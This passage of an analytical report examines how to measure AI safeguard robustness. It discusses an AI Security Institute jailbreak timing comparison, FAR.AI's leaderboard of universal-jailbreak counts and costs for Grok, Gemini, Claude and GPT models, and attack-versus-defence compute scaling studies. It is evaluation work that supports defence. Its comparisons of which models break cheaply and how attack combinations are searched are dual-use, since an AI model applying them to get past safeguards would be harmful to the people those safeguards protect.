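2. Set both systems to refuse the same share of the same harmless requests, with enough scientific ones to measure those separately.
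3. Recruit testers who have attacked neither system, assign them at random, and don't tell them which system they have.
4. Give both groups the same questions, bounties, feedback, time and number of queries, and leave both systems unpatched until the end.
5. Have graders score the answers without knowing which system produced them, and include the testers who gave up.

A third group could attack the last-generation design rebuilt with the production system's newer models. Comparing this group's results with the production group's would show what the new design adds, and comparing them with results against the original last-generation system would show what the newer models add.

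Testers would have to keep their discoveries to themselves during the trial, since passing a method from one group to the other would obscure the difference between their results. Afterwards, the researchers could try every successful attack on every system to see which attacks still work on the new design and which work only on it.

The last generation would also start at a disadvantage, because Cunningham and colleagues have published its main weaknesses. To offset this, the researchers could first have an expert team study the production system and share what it finds with the testers assigned to that system.

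If 10% of testers could find a high-risk vulnerability in the old system and 5% could in the new one, the trial would need about 340 active testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the one-sided 5% level. The 2025 programme had only 183 in total. Researchers could get more information from each tester by recording how many of the eight questions the tester managed, instead of only whether the tester passed five. Automated attackers could supply many more attempts, but researchers should report those results separately, because a defence that stops automated attacks may not stop human ones.

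## Hours, dollars and computing power needed to break a safeguard

Counting jailbreaks becomes less useful once testers can find one in every system. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. A pass-or-fail test would give all of these defences the same result, even though some took the testers minutes to break and others took many hours, a difference that matters to an attacker with little time.

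### Why cost still separates defences that all fail

Attackers with a large enough budget can break all of these defences, so testers can compare the defences by fixing a success rate and measuring the budget attackers need to reach it against each one.

Suppose an expert takes 1 hour on average to break an old defence and 40 hours to break a new one. If the expert has the same chance of a breakthrough in every hour, the probability of breaking a defence within b hours is 1 − e^(−b/m), where m is the average number of hours needed to break it.

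| Hours available | Old defence broken | New defence broken | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 2% | 61 points |
| 10 | 100% | 22% | 78 points |
| 40 | 100% | 63% | 37 points |
| 200 | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

The gain in points varies with the time allowed, but the new defence takes 40 times as long to break in every row. For real defences, this ratio may not be constant. A defence might withstand most attackers for weeks but fail immediately against someone who knows a particular trick, in which case a single average would be misleading.

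The institute argues that delay is valuable even if a defence later fails. The cost of building an AI system with a given ability has fallen quickly, so others will eventually build equally capable systems without safeguards. Strong defences on today's leading systems postpone the date when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies can use to prepare.

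An expert who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak can post it online the same evening, and the next person may need only minutes to use it. The protection then depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the weakness, so the hours needed to find a jailbreak don't show how long a safeguard will keep working.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute reports two tests done six months apart, on two leading systems also released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would produce answers to requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system and over 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the times show how much effort each system required for roughly the same result.

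The institute doesn't name the systems or say that one developer made both, so the figures don't show that any company made its own safeguards 40 times harder to break in six months. Other results from the institute suggest that the choice of systems could explain much of the difference. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent releases, while others took specialists many hours to break. Two systems released on the same day might differ as much as the two in this comparison.

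The effort needed also depends on the type of request. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended categories, and the institute often found it much easier to break the same model's safeguards in other areas. A comparison based on those areas might have shown little progress. Systems whose parameters anyone can download are even harder to protect, because an attacker can cheaply remove their training to refuse and turn off any added filters.

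A more capable model doesn't necessarily have better safeguards. When the institute compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into defences.

The 10 minutes and the 7 hours also measure different kinds of work. The earlier system had a publicly known weakness that the expert only had to find and apply, while the later one required a new method. The 10-minute figure excludes the time somebody had already spent discovering the public weakness. If that discovery had taken five hours, the two systems would have needed fairly similar amounts of work to break from scratch. But 10 minutes is the right figure for an attacker who can read about the weakness.

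Each system also faced the attackers of its own time, as in the own-date comparison. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this research, Davies emphasises that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. If the institute's experts were more skilled by the second test, the 40-fold figure would understate how much harder the later system was to break.

Giving the older system back to the same team would correct for any change in skill. If the public weakness still worked, the team would probably need 10 minutes or less, which would confirm that the older system is much faster to break today. Repairing that weakness first and then timing the team again would be more informative. If the repaired system took six hours to break, that one repair would account for most of the difference between the two systems. If it took 20 minutes, the later system's advantage would have to come from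 more than the absence of one known fault.

Several experts would need to try each system, because one time is a poor estimate of an average. Suppose the times follow the exponential distribution used in the invented example. For two equally robust systems, the probability that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is

P(ratio ≥ r) = 1/(1 + r)

For r = 40 this is about 2.4%, so the later system was probably harder to break. But the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio is about 1 to 1,600. If five experts were timed on each system and the average times had the same ratio, the interval would narrow to roughly 11 to 150. Times for applying a known weakness probably vary less than this model assumes, so the first interval may be too wide. Discovery times from Anthropic's bounty programme are uncertain for the same reason.

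### The same attacks on four models

Comparing a company's new model with its previous one shows whether its safeguards have improved, but not whether they are as good as a competitor's. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, makes this point in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its leaderboard uses other companies' current models as the baseline and runs the same attacks on all of them.

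*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the leaderboard's first edition, from July 2026. The team wrote software to combine 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

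Running every combination on every request would have cost too much. The researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tested the remaining ones on 24 others, dropping any that succeeded on fewer than half. They ran the full set of requests only on the combinations that were left.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
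|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be explained by the random draw. The 95% confidence intervals are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. But Gemini's advantage is smaller against an experienced attacker. Random combinations worked 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, while the expert's worked only 1.7 times as often.

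### What the dollar figures include

The $58 is the total spent on random attacks against Grok divided by the 63 successes, so the total must have been about $3,700, compared with about $5,000 for Gemini. Part of the difference in cost per success comes from what the researchers paid to run the models. Each success cost 4.8 times as much on Gemini as on Grok, but finding a universal jailbreak took only 3.5 times as many random combinations (an average of 56 on Gemini and 16 on Grok). If Google halved its prices, jailbreaks for Gemini would cost half as much even though its safeguards hadn't changed. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the price.

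An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first confirmed success. They assumed an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, then confirms the promising ones on a total of 103. A less careful attacker skips the short test and tries every combination on all 103 requests. The estimate accounts for many successful combinations being minor variations on one idea.

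| Method for Grok 4.5, cyber requests | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Total spending divided by successes | $24 |
| Search until one success, with a short test first | $206 |
| Search until one success, without the short test | $954 |

These three figures are for the same model in the same domain. They measure different things, so a developer could make a model seem 40 times more robust just by switching from the first method to the third. The ranking of the models is more stable, and stayed the same when the researchers changed the length of the short test, the threshold for calling an attack universal and several other settings.

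All three prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They exclude the labour of building it and the risk that a provider closes the attacker's account. The researchers therefore present the figures as a relative measure of difficulty.

FAR.AI also overstates one result in its launch announcement, saying $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. In the technical report, an attack needs to work in only one domain to count, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

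### What no successes can show

The $14,200 figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower bound, not a record of money spent before giving up. Suppose a share p of all the random combinations would work. The chance that 1,000 independent draws contain none of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations drawn this way would work. This is known as the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need about 334 combinations on average to find a success. Timm and colleagues use the same reasoning to turn an absence of successes into a minimum cost.

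The minimum applies to the average attacker. If 0.3% of combinations worked, somebody who tried only 100 would still have a 26% chance of finding one that worked. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so if each were equally likely to come up, the result would be compatible with about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The bound also can't show which of the two models is more robust. The same $14,200 appears for all 12 pairs of model and domain that had no successes, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The researchers' formula uses the price of running each model, so the bounds should differ. The number is therefore safer to read as a rough limit for the whole test than as an estimate for any one model.

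Lower bounds also make averages hard to calculate. With the method that starts with a short test, Grok's costs in the five domains were $102, $136, $164, $206 and, for biology, over $14,200. Their mean is unknown because the biology cost could be much higher than $14,200. Leaving biology out would give a mean of $152 but would ignore Grok's strongest result. Timm and colleagues instead use the median, which is $164 however high the true biology cost is.

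The expert's 500 combinations don't provide a similar statistical limit, since they weren't a random sample. But their failure is stronger practical evidence than the failure of the random ones, because the same 500 produced universal jailbreaks for Grok, a poorly defended model, 77% of the time.

### Errors in counting the jailbreaks

An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers and found that the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. At those rates, a combination would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to get a measured score of 75%, so the true number of universal jailbreaks could be considerably higher than reported.

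The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of successes. If it missed them evenly, even a combination that worked on every request would score only 67% and would not count as a universal jailbreak. This might help explain why random search found none in biology on any model. However, the judge also missed 27% of successes for explosives, which by the same reasoning would rule out universal jailbreaks there. The researchers still found some on both Grok and Gemini, so the judge's mistakes must have been concentrated on certain answers.

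Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the ranking because the error rates were similar across models. But they could compare the rate of missed successes only for Gemini and an older version of Grok. After a second review, the labelled answers from Claude and GPT models contained no successes, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown. Even so, the judge's errors alone are very unlikely to explain a difference as large as 385 successes to none.

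The researchers ran the first stage with less reasoning for the two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, than for the other two. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference works against the stronger models.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI uses these tests for its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, developers should protect their models against a set of readily available attacks, using defences that other companies have already described and deployed. A model that fails is easier to break than it needs to be, but FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as only a minimum, so a model that passes may still be insecure.

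Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that keep adapting to the model under test, because they cost too much to run at this scale. It therefore has the same weakness as fixed attack suites for image classifiers. UK AISI broke an earlier version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 with an attack outside this set. A bound of $14,200 for public techniques is thus weak evidence of what other methods would cost.

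A minimum standard is also a poor way to measure progress among models that already pass it. The same tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, either. Their successors may be much more robust or no better, and these attacks can't show which.

It is more useful for the weaker models. With the expert's combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more, and random search also found more jailbreaks for it overall. These are successive models from one developer, tested with the same attacks, unlike the institute's two unnamed systems. A single score for the company's progress would hide the improvement in biology or the lack of it elsewhere.

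FAR.AI plans to add new models and revise the attacks, so scores from different editions will be comparable only if it runs the new attacks on the old models too.

The right baseline also depends on whether attackers can choose their target. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker refused by one model may try another. If all four models were equally useful to an attacker, getting help by random search would cost $58, the cost of breaking Grok, the cheapest of the four. Making Claude ten times harder to break wouldn't change that, but bringing Grok up to Gemini's level would raise the cost to $278. If only the best-protected model could give the help an attacker needed, its safeguards would matter much more.

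### Varying attack and defence spending together

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more, which neither the institute nor FAR.AI did. It tested language models that had been turned into classifiers, for instance to identify spam emails. A classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong, so these tests need no judge. The main family of models, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

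The researchers defended each classifier with adversarial training. In every round they attacked the current version, added 200 of the altered examples to a collection, and trained the classifier on a mixture of altered and ordinary text. They saved a copy after each round, then attacked the saved copies with increasing amounts of computing power. The result resembles an attack-defence grid whose axes are training computing and attack computing instead of dates.

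For each copy, Howe and colleagues could then work out how much computing an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. Plotting this against the computing spent on defence gives a curve along which attack success stays at 2%. Both axes are logarithmic, so if the curve is a straight line with slope k,

A = A₀ × (D/D₀)ᵏ

where D is the computing spent on defence, A is the computing needed for the attack, and A₀ and D₀ are the starting amounts. Here is what different slopes would mean if both sides started with 100 units:

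| Defence computing | Attack computing needed, slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

With a slope of 1, attack success stays at 2% when both sides increase their spending by the same factor. With a slope of 0.5, if the defender spends 16 times as much, the attacker needs to spend only 4 times as much to keep the success rate at 2%. If the attacker also spends 16 times as much, the rate rises above 2%. This defender would have to spend four times as much (2^(1/0.5)) to cancel a doubling of the attacker's computing.

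Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every size of model, so attackers gained whenever both sides doubled their computing. The slope only describes how the requirements grow, so it doesn't show whether attacking took less computing in total than defending. The height of the curve shows how much computing an attack needs. The attacks also worked on one message at a time, so an attacker has to use more computing for each new message, while the defender trains the model once.

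### Why model size moves the curve

For larger models, the curve moved upwards and to the left, meaning that an attacker needed more computing to overcome a given amount of defensive training. Larger models learned more from each altered example and needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness. Each step of an attack runs the model, so it takes more computing when the model is larger. Each training round also takes more, and larger models needed more computing in total to reach a given level of robustness. Even so, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew.

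Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That extrapolates beyond the models they tested and depends on developers using the defensive training. Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack.

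The curve also depends on each side's methods. When Howe and colleagues tested the trained models against attacks that weren't used in training, the slopes were even less favourable to the defender. More efficient defensive training might have improved the defender's slopes, and the experiment didn't include the filters that companies add around their models. The experiment also varied the computing available for known attacks, which may be a poor guide to the effort needed to invent a new one. The institute's expert spent seven hours developing a new method, and extra computing for an old method might not have produced the same result.

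### Holding the attack fixed as models grow

A company planning its next model may want to know how much more it will have to spend on defence. Canale (2026) addressed this question in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* by reanalysing Howe and colleagues' public data. He registered his method before looking at the outcomes, which made it harder to choose an analysis for its result.

Canale's main analysis used spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each. Every classifier faced an attack with the same number of steps. He measured how much computing the defence used, including the search for altered examples, before attack success fell to 10% and stayed there at the next check. The classifier also had to stay within two percentage points of its original accuracy on ordinary messages, so it couldn't reach the target by labelling everything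 as spam.

The computing needed for defence was proportional to N^0.60 (95% confidence interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much computing for defence, or between 2.6 and 6 times across the interval. Its original training would need ten times as much, so defence would take a smaller share of the total. In Canale's data this share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

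An exponent below 1 is good for the defender here, although a slope below 1 is bad for the defender in the earlier study. The two numbers measure different relationships:

| | Quantity measured | Compared with | Held fixed | Meaning of a value below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Attack computing | Defence computing | Model size and 2% attack success | Attackers gain when both sides double their computing |
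| Canale | Defence computing | Model size | Attack steps and 10% attack success | Defence takes a smaller share of training as models grow |

Canale's exponent may be too low because the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest models had 60 rounds of defensive training and the largest had 5, and the attacks used in training became stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably made the small models seem to need more computing power to defend than they do. The four smallest sizes all had the same procedure, but their exponent was 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the changes in procedure lowered the overall exponent.

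Other choices made less difference. Changing the target to 5% or 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and the exponents ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 on three other classification tasks. The study is a preprint by a single author and uses the same experiments as Howe and colleagues, so it can't independently confirm their results. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

Sometimes we know only a lower bound on how much training a defence needs. When Howe and colleagues trained models against a much weaker attack, the training never cut the stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the model and task. Reaching the target with that method would take more training than the researchers did, if it is possible at all. Leaving out the runs that missed the target would make the defence seem to need less training than it does.

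Holding the attack fixed also leaves out the growth in attackers' budgets. Suppose a company builds a model ten times larger while attackers increase their computing tenfold. By Canale's estimate, the larger model needs four times as much defence computing against the original attack. If the slope of the attack-defence curve were 0.5, withstanding the stronger attack would multiply this by 10^(1/0.5), or 100. If the two effects simply multiply, the company would need 400 times as much defence computing for a model with ten times the training budget. Defence would then take 40 times as large a share of that budget, even though Canale's exponent is below 1. The slope here is invented, and the two effects may not simply multiply.
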